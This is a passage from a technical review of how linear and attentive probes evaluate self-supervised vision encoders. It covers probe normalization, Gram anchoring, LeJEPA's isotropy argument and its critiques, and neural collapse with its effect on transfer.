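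Marks and colleagues also suggest that architecture explains most of the gap between masked and contrastive methods. Masked methods usually use vision transformers, while many older contrastive results come from ResNets. For the two methods they could test on both architectures, DINO and MoCo v3, switching to a transformer raised fine-tuned accuracy relative to linear accuracy. Architecture probably accounts for part of the gap, but it cannot explain He and colleagues' results, since MAE, BEiT and MoCo v3 all used the same ViT-L.

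### How the probe's settings affect the score

Disagreements can also come from how researchers fit the probe. Activations vary over a much wider range in some encoders than in others. *Rethinking Evaluation Protocols of Visual Representations Learned via Self-supervised Learning* (2023) points out that a linear classifier can correct for a different average activation by changing its bias b, but has to rescale its weights to correct for a different spread. This rescaling makes the result more sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

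A common remedy is to normalize each activation before it reaches the classifier, by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ. The probe then computes

w·(h − μ)/σ + b = (w/σ)·h + (b − w·μ/σ)

where the division by σ applies to each activation separately. The right-hand side is still a weighted sum of the original activations plus a constant, so normalization does not let the probe represent anything new. It can still change the score because researchers stop fitting after a fixed number of steps. If an activation varies by only a hundredth as much as another, it needs a weight 100 times larger to have the same effect, and training may end before the weight gets there. The loss is convex, but that does not guarantee that the fit will reach the minimum in time.

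Marks and colleagues found that normalization greatly improved the scores of some models, especially those trained by masked image modeling, and had no significant effect on others, such as DINO. Without normalization, differences between the two groups' scores could partly reflect the scale of their activations. The linear and nearest-neighbor rankings on ImageNet had a correlation of 0.99 after normalization. In their linear tests, He and colleagues normalized the activations, so scale is unlikely to explain MAE's lower score. *Self-Supervised Learning with a Multi-Task Latent Space Objective* also standardizes activations, to avoid choosing a learning rate separately for each model.

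A trained probe can also hide real differences between encoders. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) removed a component of the patch vectors that reflected a patch's position instead of its content. The linear score on ImageNet barely changed, since a trained classifier can learn to ignore that component by itself.

### Learning which patches to use

A vision transformer produces one vector for each patch and usually one more, the class token, which can gather information about the whole image. A standard linear probe uses either the class token or the average of the patch vectors. This suits methods such as DINO, which train the class token to represent the image. MAE's loss, however, applies only to patches, so its class token has no training task of its own. *Beyond [cls]* (2024) found that in masked models the class token spreads its attention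 more evenly over the patches than it does in DINO, so background patches count for nearly as much as the object.

One alternative is a more powerful probe. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), a guide for practitioners, describes using a small network of two or three layers in place of the linear classifier. Attentive probing makes a more specific change, by learning which patches to pool. In its simplest form, it learns one vector q, called a query. For patch vectors x₁, x₂ and so on, it computes

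aₙ = exp(q·xₙ) / Σₘ exp(q·xₘ)

y = Σₙ aₙxₙ

The weights aₙ are positive and add up to 1, so y is a weighted average of the patches. A linear classifier then predicts the category from y. Training adjusts q and the classifier together while the encoder stays frozen. If q is zero, every patch gets the same weight and the method reduces to a linear probe on the average.

A 224-by-224-pixel image has 196 patches of the usual 16-by-16-pixel size. If a bird covers ten of them, a plain average gives the bird about 5% of the weight. With attention pooling, if the query's dot product with each bird patch is 3 higher than with every other patch, the bird gets about 52%.

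*Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compared many versions of this method. On a ViT-B trained with MAE, averaging the patches gave 66.7% on ImageNet. A single query, which adds only 768 weights to the probe, gave 71.7%. The paper's own version learns 32 queries by default, and each produces a different part of y. Queries that concentrated on the object contributed more to accuracy than those that spread over the background. The table compares this version with linear evaluation and with fine-tuned scores from the original papers.

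| Method | Encoder | Linear | Attentive | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimMIM (masked) | ViT-B | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |
| MAE (masked) | ViT-B | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| DINO | ViT-B | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.3% | 75.1% | 77.7% |
| CAPI (masked) | ViT-L | 81.5% | 83.6% | – |
| CLIP (images matched to captions) | ViT-L | 82.3% | 83.4% | – |

Methods that train patch vectors gained the most. DiT, an image generator, had the largest gain, from 32.7% to 57.0%. As a result, MAE overtook BYOL and CAPI overtook CLIP.

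DINO and MAE are the most directly comparable because they use the same architecture. Attentive probing reduces DINO's lead from 9.6 points to 2.2, so most of MAE's deficit on linear evaluation came from how the probe combined patches. After fine-tuning, MAE is 0.8 points ahead. Compared with MAE, SimMIM is further behind DINO on attentive probing and further ahead of it after fine-tuning. The rest of the disagreement between linear evaluation and fine-tuning probably comes from features that need more nonlinear processing than a weighted average provides.

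Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, found that the ranking of methods could depend on the probe, even among methods that all learn by filling in masked patches. On ViT-S, their smallest encoder, I-JEPA beat MAE by 52.4% to 49.8% with a linear probe, but MAE won by 66.4% to 61.9% with an attentive one. On ViT-L, MAE beat data2vec 2.0 by 75.5% to 72.7% with a linear probe but trailed it slightly, at 79.5% to 80.0%, with an attentive one. Lowe and colleagues' own method, Bootleg, trains an encoder to predict several hidden layers of a slowly updated copy of itself. It beat all of these methods with both probes, though on ViT-L its lead over MAE shrank from 3.6 points with the linear probe to 1.1 with the attentive one.

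### Patch features that get worse as the linear score improves

Two linear probes on the same encoder can also disagree if they use different parts of its output. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision transformer with 6.7 billion weights, trained with both DINO's loss, which applies to whole images, and the iBOT loss, which has the network predict representations of hidden patches. During training, the researchers fitted one linear classifier to the class token to predict ImageNet categories and another to the patch vectors to label regions of photographs. ImageNet accuracy improved throughout, but accuracy on regions peaked at about 200,000 steps and then fell below its early level.

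The patch vectors had become less specific to their location. At 200,000 steps, a patch was similar mainly to other patches of the same object. By 600,000 steps, it was also similar to many unrelated patches, and the patches were becoming more like the class token. Anyone using ImageNet accuracy alone to decide when to stop would have trained well past the point where the patch features were best.

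The paper's remedy, called Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference. Let X_S be a matrix whose rows are the current network's patch vectors for one image, each scaled to length 1, and let X_G be the same matrix for the earlier network. The additional loss is

L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

which is the sum of the squared entries of the difference. Each entry of X_S X_Sᵀ is the cosine similarity between two patches, so the loss pushes the network to restore the earlier pattern of similarities. It does not require the vectors themselves to match. If all the patch vectors rotated together, the loss would stay the same, and a newly fitted linear probe could read them equally well.

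The researchers added this loss after a million steps, and the patch features improved within the next 10,000. The table shows the effect on linear probes for three tasks. ADE20k is a dataset of scenes with labeled regions, and its score measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones. The NYU score is the error in estimating distance, so lower is better.

| Training | ImageNet | ADE20k | NYU error |
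|---|---|---|---|
| Without Gram anchoring | 88.2% | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| With Gram anchoring | 88.0% | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| With Gram anchoring and larger images for the earlier network | 88.0% | 55.7 | 0.281 |

Selecting by ImageNet accuracy would have ruled out a change that lowered that accuracy by 0.2 points but raised the ADE20k score by 5.4. Reference networks from 100,000 and 200,000 steps worked about equally well, but one from a million steps made the results worse because its patch features had already deteriorated. Other groups have since adopted the method. *HERO* (2026), an encoder for microscope images of tissue, uses it in a second stage of training.

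A more detailed follow-up suggests that "patch features" covers several properties that do not improve together. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained vision transformers of four sizes with DINO's loss alone and with iBOT added. They used linear regression to predict visual properties such as average color, edge direction and texture from the patch vectors. They also tested whether a patch from a cropped image was most similar to patches from the corresponding place in the original.

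Adding iBOT improved nearest-neighbor classification on ImageNet at every model size, but its effect on local information depended on model size. In the two smaller models, color and texture stayed about as decodable as before, while matching patches by location became much less accurate. In the two larger models, matching stayed as accurate or improved, while all six measures of color and texture became less decodable at the last layer. Tracking objects through video, which relies on matching patches, got worse in the smaller models and slightly better in the larger ones. Someone relying on a linear probe for color and texture would have expected tracking to get worse in the larger models.

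Gram anchoring did not reliably improve both properties either. When Weng and colleagues used a network trained without iBOT as the reference, matching improved substantially in ViT-B. In ViT-L, color and texture became more decodable in the deep layers, but matching did not consistently improve.

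## Training objectives derived from the linear probe

Researchers developed most of the designs described so far before measuring them with a linear probe. In two theories, they instead start by working out which representation would allow a linear probe to do best, then derive a training loss that pushes an encoder toward it. One theory assumes that researchers know which changes to an image leave its label the same, while the other assumes that they know nothing about the task.

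### A representation for every permitted task

Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, start from augmentations such as cropping and color distortion. They call two inputs equivalent if an augmentation turns one into the other, which divides all inputs into K equivalence classes. These classes are much finer than ordinary categories, since one may contain only the altered versions of a single photograph. A task is invariant if its label never changes within a class. For random crops, "Is this a dog?" is roughly invariant, but "Is the dog in the left half of the picture?" is not.

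An encoder is ideal, in their sense, if it meets two requirements. For every invariant task, some linear probe must make no errors. And when researchers fit a probe to only n labeled examples, its expected error on the worst such task must be as low as possible, for every n. Dubois and colleagues proved that an encoder is ideal if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

1. **Linear predictability:** a linear classifier can identify an input's equivalence class from its representation.
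2. **Invariance:** equivalent inputs have identical representations.
3. **Dimension:** the representations span at least K − 1 dimensions.

The third condition is there because a task can group the classes in any way. Suppose the encoder places four classes (cats, dogs, oranges and lemons) at the corners of a square. A straight line can cut off any single corner, so a linear classifier can identify each class. But no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair, which is the XOR problem again. In three dimensions, the encoder can place the four classes at the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can then separate any group of corners from the rest.

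Invariance matters when labels are scarce. If all members of a class have the same representation, a probe that gets one of them right gets them all right, so it needs only one labeled example per class. Errors come only from classes that are missing from the labeled data. With K equally common classes, the worst-case expected error is therefore the chance that n random examples miss a given class:

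(1 − 1/K)ⁿ

With 100 classes and 200 labeled examples, this is about 13%. If stronger augmentations merged the 100 classes into 50, it would fall to 1.8%. Dubois and colleagues conclude that augmentations should be as strong as possible without changing labels. When they trained encoders with four strengths of augmentation, stronger augmentation gave better accuracy from few labels.

For real images, K is probably too large for any practical encoder to have K − 1 dimensions. Dubois and colleagues treat the third condition as a reason to make representations wider than usual.

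### A projection head on one side only

If researchers knew every image's equivalence class, they could train the encoder together with a linear classifier that predicts the class. Dubois and colleagues proved that when the classes are equally common and the vectors have length 1 and enough dimensions, any encoder that minimizes the classification loss is ideal. Such an encoder maps each class to a single point and spaces the points evenly, a pattern called neural collapse when it occurs in networks trained on labels.

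In practice the classes are unknown, and only the augmentations show which images belong together. With φ for the encoder and g for the projection head, SimCLR's similarity score for two views x and x′ is (leaving out the scaling of lengths)

g(φ(x′)) · g(φ(x))

Dubois and colleagues' version, CISSL, removes the head from one side:

g(φ(x′)) · φ(x)

A linear probe computes w · φ(x) for some weights w. CISSL's score has the same form, with g(φ(x′)) in place of w, so training uses φ(x) the same way the probe will. SimCLR passes φ(x) through a nonlinear head, so its loss can be low even if only that head can decode the class from φ(x). Dubois and colleagues proved that with unlimited data and perfect optimization, CISSL learns an ideal encoder and SimCLR does not.

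The same reasoning applies to other probes. If the probe will be a small nonlinear network, its hidden layers should go on the side where CISSL has no head. Dubois and colleagues tested this with a second method, DISSL, in which a "teacher" sorts images into clusters and a "student" predicts the cluster with a linear classifier. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, a probe with two hidden layers scored 47.5% on an encoder trained for such probes and 46.4% on one trained for linear probes.

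The table shows linear evaluation on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 after 100 epochs. SwAV is an earlier clustering method.

| Method | Width of representation | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 2,048 | 65.1% |
| SwAV | 2,048 | 64.6% |
| CISSL | 8,192 | 67.7% |
| DISSL | 8,192 | 68.9% |

The two new methods also use representations four times as wide, so the probe has four times as many weights. Dubois and colleagues found that most of CISSL's gain over SimCLR on ImageNet came from this extra width. On TinyImageNet, where they made the changes one at a time, the one-sided head raised accuracy from 44.9% to 45.8%, and widening the representation then raised it to 47.6%. The evidence for the dimension condition is therefore stronger than the evidence for the one-sided head. Extra width helped nonlinear probes less than linear ones, as the theory predicts, because a more flexible probe needs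 fewer dimensions to separate the same groups.

### Equal variance when the task is unknown

Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, do without equivalence classes. They ask how a representation should divide its variance among directions if the task could depend on any of them. Their argument uses ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It chooses the weights β that minimize

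‖y − Zβ‖² + c‖β‖²

where Z has one row per example containing its representation, y holds the labels, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty shrinks the weights, and it shrinks them most in directions where the representation varies little. Let λₖ be the variation along direction k, or more exactly the k-th eigenvalue of ZᵀZ. On average over noise in the labels, ridge regression recovers only a fraction

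λₖ / (λₖ + c)

of the true weight in that direction. The table compares two representations with the same total variation.

| Eigenvalues | Share of true weight kept (c = 0.5) | Total variance of weights (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 2 |
| 1.8 and 0.2 | 0.78 and 0.29 | about 5.6 |

A task that depends on the second direction is much harder for the uneven representation, which keeps only 29% of the weight, while a task that depends on the first direction is slightly easier. Whenever the eigenvalues are unequal, at least one is below their average, so some task does worse than it would with equal eigenvalues. Equal variance in every direction, called isotropy, is therefore the safest choice if the task could be anything.

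The last column covers regression without a penalty, where the fitted weights are correct on average but vary between training sets because of label noise. Their total variance, in units of the noise variance, is the sum of 1/λₖ. This is 1/1 + 1/1 = 2 for the even representation and 1/1.8 + 1/0.2 ≈ 5.6 for the uneven one.

The most uncertain weight in the uneven representation has little effect on predictions because it multiplies the activation along the weak direction, which barely varies. Summed over the training examples, noise adds 2 units of variance to the predictions for both the even and uneven representations. The uneven representation becomes a problem if new inputs vary more along the weak direction than the training inputs did.

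For linear probes, Balestriero and LeCun's argument requires only equal variance in every direction, which distributions of many shapes have. They arrive at the Gaussian, or bell curve, by also considering probes that average the labels of nearby examples. These probes are biased wherever the density of examples changes quickly, because more of the neighbors come from the denser side. For a given total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimizes the measure of density change in their formula for the bias.

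### Checking the shape with random projections

Comparing a batch of long vectors with a Gaussian directly is expensive. Balestriero and LeCun's regularizer, SIGReg, reduces the problem to many comparisons in one dimension:

1. Draw random directions a of length 1. They recommend 1,024.
2. For each direction, compute a·z for the vector z of every image in the batch, which gives one number per image.
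3. Measure how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Average the result over the directions, and draw new directions at the next training step.

For the third step they use the Epps–Pulley test:

N ∫ |f(t) − exp(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt, where f(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(i t a·zₙ)

Here N is the number of images and w(t) is a weight that keeps the integral finite. The function f describes the distribution of the projected numbers, and exp(−t²/2) is what f would be if that distribution were a standard Gaussian. The test has bounded gradients, so a few extreme vectors can't destabilize training.

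SIGReg relies on the Cramér–Wold theorem, which states that a distribution in many dimensions is determined by its projections onto all directions. So if every projection is a standard Gaussian, the distribution is an isotropic Gaussian. Checking projections can reveal problems that variances and correlations miss. For example, let x be a standard Gaussian variable, and let y equal x or −x with equal probability. Plotted together, they form an X. Each has variance 1 and their correlation is zero, but their sum is zero half the time, so the projection onto the diagonal is not Gaussian. Balestriero and LeCun hid a pattern of this shape in two of 1,024 coordinates, and minimizing SIGReg with only ten new directions per step removed it.

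LeJEPA's full loss is

(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

with λ = 0.05 as the suggested setting. The prediction loss is the squared distance between each view's vector and the average vector of the same image's larger crops. SIGReg also keeps the encoder from giving every image the same vector, so LeJEPA doesn't need BYOL's predictor or second network.

Balestriero and LeCun report that a ViT-H trained with LeJEPA, a transformer with over 600 million weights, scored 79% on ImageNet under linear evaluation. DINOv2 had already scored higher with the much smaller ViT-B. LeJEPA's main advantage was simplicity. With the same loss, about 50 architectures all scored between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-category subset of ImageNet. LeJEPA's training loss also has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with linear accuracy, or nearly 0.99 after a correction for λ. Researchers could therefore use the loss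 to choose settings without labels, as they can with RankMe and LiDAR for other methods.

This test does not fully match the theory, which concerns the representation that the probe takes as input. LeJEPA applies its loss to the output of a projection head, which the probe does not use.

### Does training reach the Gaussian?

In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue that SIGReg enforces its target only weakly and that the target is too strict. They built batches of 256 vectors with 64 dimensions, confined each batch to a smaller random subspace, and adjusted the vectors to minimize SIGReg. At the usual 5% level, the Epps–Pulley test accepted as Gaussian every batch confined to 48 dimensions and 90% of those confined to 32. Some of these collapsed batches had lower SIGReg values than true Gaussian samples.

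Using more directions did not help, and Das and Chaudhari's analysis explains why. If vectors fill only r of d dimensions but keep the same total variance, the variance of their projections differs from one random direction to another. The size of these differences, itself measured as a variance, is

2(d − r) / (r(d + 2))

For d = 64 and r = 48, this signal is about 0.010. For a true Gaussian, a variance estimated from N samples also fluctuates by about 2/N, which is 0.008 for a batch of 256. The signal is therefore barely larger than the noise, and neither depends on the number of directions. With 1,024 images, the noise falls to 0.002, and the test correctly rejected the batches confined to 48 dimensions.

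*Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) reports the same weakness and also finds that LeJEPA collapses to fewer dimensions. It explains that most one-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data look nearly Gaussian whatever the data's shape, so the number of random directions needed to find an exception grows exponentially with dimension. Balestriero and LeCun had anticipated this objection, arguing that networks produce smooth distributions, which need fewer directions, and that new directions drawn at every step accumulate over training. But drawing new directions does not solve the problem Das and Chaudhari identified, because batch size was the limit in their experiment.

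The effect of the number of directions on accuracy seems to depend on the setting. *VISReg* (2026), which proposes a modified regularizer, trained a small transformer on one GPU with a ten-category dataset and found that SIGReg's accuracy differed by 13.88 points between 128 and 1,024 directions. In Balestriero and LeCun's own ImageNet tests, going from 512 to 2,048 directions usually changed accuracy by less than one point.

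Das and Chaudhari also measured the isotropy of vectors from trained LeJEPA encoders, using the participation ratio, (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ², which equals the number of dimensions if all the eigenvalues λₖ are equal. The two representations in the ridge example have ratios of 2 and about 1.2. LeJEPA's ratio stayed far below the number of dimensions throughout training.

The vectors' lengths also depended on their directions, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Das and Chaudhari attribute this to the prediction loss. If the vectors for all views of image i have length ρᵢ, and Dᵢ measures how much their directions disagree, the loss is proportional to Σ ρᵢ²Dᵢ. Suppose two images have disagreements of 0.1 and 0.4, and the encoder must give one of them length 1 and the other length 2. Giving the longer vectors to the more consistent image makes the sum 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, and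 the reverse makes it 1.7. The prediction loss therefore favors shorter vectors for ambiguous images, such as those in which the object is partly hidden, and this conflicts with the part of LeJEPA's loss that pushes the vectors toward an isotropic Gaussian.

To test whether it is worth enforcing independence between an embedding's length and direction, Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties. One matches the distribution of lengths to a Gaussian's, one spreads the directions evenly, and an optional third enforces the independence. They trained a ViT-B on ImageNet-100, which has 100 of ImageNet's categories, and averaged linear-probe accuracy over three runs.

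| Regularizer | Accuracy | Dependence of length on direction |
|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | 78.92% | 86.8 |
| Length, direction and independence | 79.98% | 18.7 |
| Length and direction only | 81.00% | 114.7 |

The first change brought the vectors closer to a Gaussian and raised accuracy by about a point. Dropping the independence penalty moved them further from a Gaussian and raised accuracy by another point. PolarReg, a refined version that gives each vector its own target length and direction at every step, reached 82.42% accuracy.

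On the full ImageNet, PolarReg scored 75.5% with a ViT-B after 100 epochs, compared with 72.1% for Das and Chaudhari's own run of LeJEPA. With a ViT-L, they reported 77.2% for PolarReg and 75.6% for LeJEPA. The ViT-L gap may be overstated, because Balestriero and LeCun reported up to 77.1% for LeJEPA with a ViT-L, using a probe fitted while the encoder was training. Older methods still score higher. For example, a ViT-B trained for 400 epochs scored 79.8% with iBOT and 76.7% with PolarReg.

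These results weaken the case for a full Gaussian more than the case for equal variance. Das and Chaudhari proved that if the lengths and directions match their targets exactly, every eigenvalue lies within 2/√d of 1, regardless of how length and direction depend on each other. With 256 dimensions, the eigenvalues would be between 0.875 and 1.125. Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.5 would keep between 64% and 69% of each weight, close to the 67% for perfect isotropy. PolarReg therefore meets most of what the ridge argument requires, even though it doesn't make length and direction independent as they are in a Gaussian.

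### Other assumptions, other targets

Das and Chaudhari object more generally that isotropy is optimal only in the worst case over all tasks. Real tasks have structure, and if most of them depend on the same few directions, giving those directions more variance would help. In the ridge example, a task along the first direction keeps 78% of its weight with unequal variances and 67% with equal ones.

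Two variants of LeJEPA show that the best target depends on the assumed tasks and probes. *MM-LeJEPA* (Bai, Gong and colleagues, 2026) expresses LeJEPA's assumption as a matrix W, which records how strongly tasks tend to depend on each direction and each pair of directions. LeJEPA makes W a multiple of the identity matrix, so no direction is favored. *MM-LeJEPA* studies encoders for sound and video, where a task such as recognizing a guitar can use the same content from both. Assuming such tasks adds terms to W, and the best target becomes a Gaussian in which the sound and video vectors are correlated.

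*SPHERE-JEPA* (Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the worst-case approach but allows representations that lie on a curved surface. Its target is a uniform distribution on a sphere. This distribution has equal variance in every direction, so it suits a linear probe, and it has no dense center to bias the nearest-neighbor average. The paper reports a gain of 1.8 points over LeJEPA in linear evaluation of a ViT-B on ImageNet. A standard Gaussian target is similar, because in 256 dimensions its vectors have lengths of about 16, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, and so already lie near a sphere.

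*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026), which came out before Das and Chaudhari's critique, gives a different argument for the Gaussian. It assumes that hidden variables such as position and lighting generate each image through an unknown nonlinear process. It proves that if these variables are independent Gaussians that change slightly between views, an encoder that perfectly minimizes LeJEPA's loss recovers them up to a rotation, so a linear probe could read every one of them.

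The proof compares how strongly different functions of the hidden variables correlate between views. If a variable has correlation 0.9 between views, so does a linear function of it, but a purely quadratic one has 0.9² = 0.81 and a purely cubic one about 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore lowers the correlation between views and raises the prediction loss. Klindt and colleagues proved that, within the class of worlds they consider, only Gaussian variables give this guarantee.

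However, the theorem's Gaussian assumption applies to the world's hidden variables. The proof requires only that the representation have equal variances and zero correlations. In simulations with up to 2,048 hidden variables, VICReg, which controls only variances and correlations, recovered the hidden variables as well as SIGReg did, with R² above 0.999 for both. Real data may also violate the Gaussian assumption. For a simulated robot arm with two joints, LeJEPA recovered the joint angles with an R² of 0.95 when the angles followed a Gaussian, but never above 0.5 overall when they came from the arm's movements during actual tasks.

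Klindt and colleagues also fitted linear probes for labeled factors of variation in natural images. LeJEPA scored higher on average than DINO, DINOv2 and DINOv3. This is some evidence that the approach works outside the theorem's assumptions, although they acknowledge that the encoder only approximately met the Gaussian target.

### Tasks outside the theories, and what the model uses

Neither theory covers tasks whose labels depend on properties that the augmentations change. If the augmentations change colors, Dubois and colleagues' second condition requires a red flower and a recolored blue copy to have the same representation, so no probe, linear or not, could distinguish them by color. Their theorem excludes such tasks by definition. LeJEPA's ridge argument compares representations that contain the same features and differ only in how much each feature varies, so it can't show which features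 an encoder should have. LeJEPA's prediction loss, like SimCLR's, pushes the encoder to discard whatever differs between views.

However, both theories include many tasks that nobody would want to solve. With only 100 equivalence classes, there are about 10³⁰ ways to label the classes yes or no, nearly all of them arbitrary. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that the best representation for the meaningful tasks alone would be different, and that defining this set of tasks is an open problem.

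In both theories, an encoder is also evaluated by what a newly fitted probe could do with its output, without considering how the rest of a system uses that output. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows that this use can matter. The paper studies LeWorldModel, which uses SIGReg and plans actions for simulated robots. To plan, the model predicts the representation that each sequence of actions would lead to, and chooses the sequence whose predicted representation is closest to the goal's.

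Suppose a robot's state has two coordinates, with variances 4 and 1 in the training data. To equalize the variances, the encoder halves the first coordinate. One plan would miss the goal by 1.5 in the first coordinate, and another would miss by 1 in the second. The true squared errors are 2.25 and 1, so the second plan is better. In the representation, the squared errors are about 0.56 and 1, so the planner chooses the first plan.

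Kang and colleagues proved that this kind of mistake can persist even when the model's predictions become perfect. In a two-dimensional simulation, reducing the system's randomness by a factor of 30 substantially lowered prediction error but hardly changed the loss from choosing worse actions. When they let the model learn unequal variances with the same total, planning succeeded more often in all four test environments, though allowing more inequality did not always help. Klindt and colleagues had proved that planning in LeJEPA's representation can be optimal, but their theorem assumes the true variables have equal variances, so the encoder does not need to rescale them.

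In the robot example, a linear probe could recover both coordinates exactly before the rescaling, and could still do so afterward by doubling one of its weights. The planner cannot make that correction because it measures distance with fixed weights.

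## What is lost when features are trained to separate one set of labels

Dubois et al. and Balestriero and LeCun designed their losses so that linear probes would succeed on many possible tasks. Ordinary supervised training does something similar for a single task. The last layer of a typical classifier works like a linear probe for the training labels, applied to the representation h from the layer before it, except that training it also updates the encoder. The encoder therefore learns to make those labels linearly readable, and the loss does not directly reward keeping any other information.

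### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied how h changes when training continues after a network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. The loss can still fall at that stage, as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers. They trained three types of network on seven image datasets and found that h moved toward the pattern they named neural collapse, which has four parts:

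1. All training examples of a class converge to one point, the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and spread out at equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The classifier in effect chooses the class whose average is nearest.

With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class averages approaches −1/(C − 1). Two classes end up in opposite directions, three at 120° from each other, and ten at about 96°.

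Theorists first explained this pattern with a simplified model that ignores the images and lets training place each h anywhere, usually with a penalty on its length. In this model, the best position is the same for every example of a class. The more recent paper *Neural collapse is globally optimal in deep regularized ResNets and Transformers*, which *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) cites, extends the theory to realistic architectures.

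Suppose a network classifies ten animal species, and half the photographs of each species show the animal facing left. After full collapse, h has only ten possible values, one per species. A cat facing left and a cat facing right have the same h, so a probe for direction must give both the same answer, and its accuracy is 50%. A more powerful probe would do no better because the information about direction has been lost, whereas in the XOR example the information was present in a form that a linear classifier could not use. If 80% of the horses faced left, a probe could use the species to reach 53% by predicting "left" for every horse, but it still could not distinguish the horses facing left from those facing right.

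*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) gives a similar example with coarse labels. If a network learns to sort ten kinds of image into "animals" and "objects", with five kinds in each group, full collapse reduces its representation to two points. No classifier using this representation can then identify the ten kinds with more than 20% accuracy.

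Real networks do not collapse this far on new images. Hui and colleagues found that the variation within classes, relative to the variation between class averages, often approached zero on training images but never became negligible on test images. More collapse on the training images still went with less useful features. Hui and colleagues trained networks to separate odd from even digits, or animals from objects, and saved copies at different stages of training. The more collapsed copies were less accurate when fine-tuned to recognize the individual digits or kinds of object.

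Even on training images, collapse can leave small differences that a probe can use. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until the standard measures showed collapse. Full collapse would limit a probe for the original classes to 50% accuracy, but the representations of each merged class still formed two smaller clusters. Yang and colleagues found these clusters with a method that did not use the original labels, then fitted a linear probe to them. The probe identified the original class of over 93% of test images, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

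The smaller clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs. A linear probe can recover the small differences between them by using large weights, although a ridge penalty would discourage this. Whether the smaller clusters appear depends on the network and the classes. Yang and colleagues saw them in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older architecture. When they trained on natural groups of similar classes, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, as did crabs and lobsters.

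### Better separation and worse transfer

The amount of separation between classes also matters in ordinary training, short of full collapse. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet labels, with eight networks for each. One was standard cross-entropy with softmax. Label smoothing slightly lowers the target probability for the correct class and shares the difference among all classes. Dropout randomly sets some of the activations in h to zero during training. One method penalizes large scores, and another penalizes large final-layer weights. Two others rescale vectors to a fixed length; one rescales the scores, and the other rescales both h and the weights. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, and squared error fits the scores to target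 numbers.

They measured class separation with the index

R² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall)

where distance is one minus cosine similarity. If two images of the same class are 0.2 apart on average and two images from the whole dataset are 0.8 apart, R² is 0.75. Full collapse gives 1. They then fitted linear probes to h on eight other datasets. The table shows the results for two of these, dishes of food and models of car.

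| Training loss | ImageNet | R² | Food probe | Cars probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 74.6% | 60.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 72.7% | 54.8% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 72.6% | 54.7% |
| Rescaled scores | 77.8% | 0.517 | 66.3% | 45.4% |
| Penalty on final weights | 77.7% | 0.572 | 70.6% | 50.3% |
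| Penalty on scores | 77.7% | 0.601 | 68.1% | 48.3% |
| Rescaled h and weights | 77.9% | 0.641 | 62.0% | 36.7% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 39.8% | 15.3% |

Standard cross-entropy gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy but the best features for most other datasets. Across the nine losses, those that separated the classes more tended to have lower average probe accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). Rescaling h and the weights raised accuracy by 0.9 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 23.6 points on cars.

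These losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature τ. When h and the weights have fixed lengths, each score is a cosine similarity divided by τ. Suppose an image has similarity 0.2 to the correct one of 1,000 classes and 0 to the others. At τ = 0.01, the correct class already has a probability of almost 1, so the loss can barely fall further. At τ = 0.08, the probability is only about 1%, and training keeps pulling the image toward its class. A higher temperature should therefore produce tighter classes.

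Raising τ from 0.01 to 0.04 increased ImageNet accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6% and R² from 0.236 to 0.562, while probe accuracy on cars fell from 62.9% to 45.1%. Raising τ again to 0.08 made the loss tighten the classes further, increasing R² to 0.770, but ImageNet accuracy did not improve and probe accuracy on cars fell to 25.7%.

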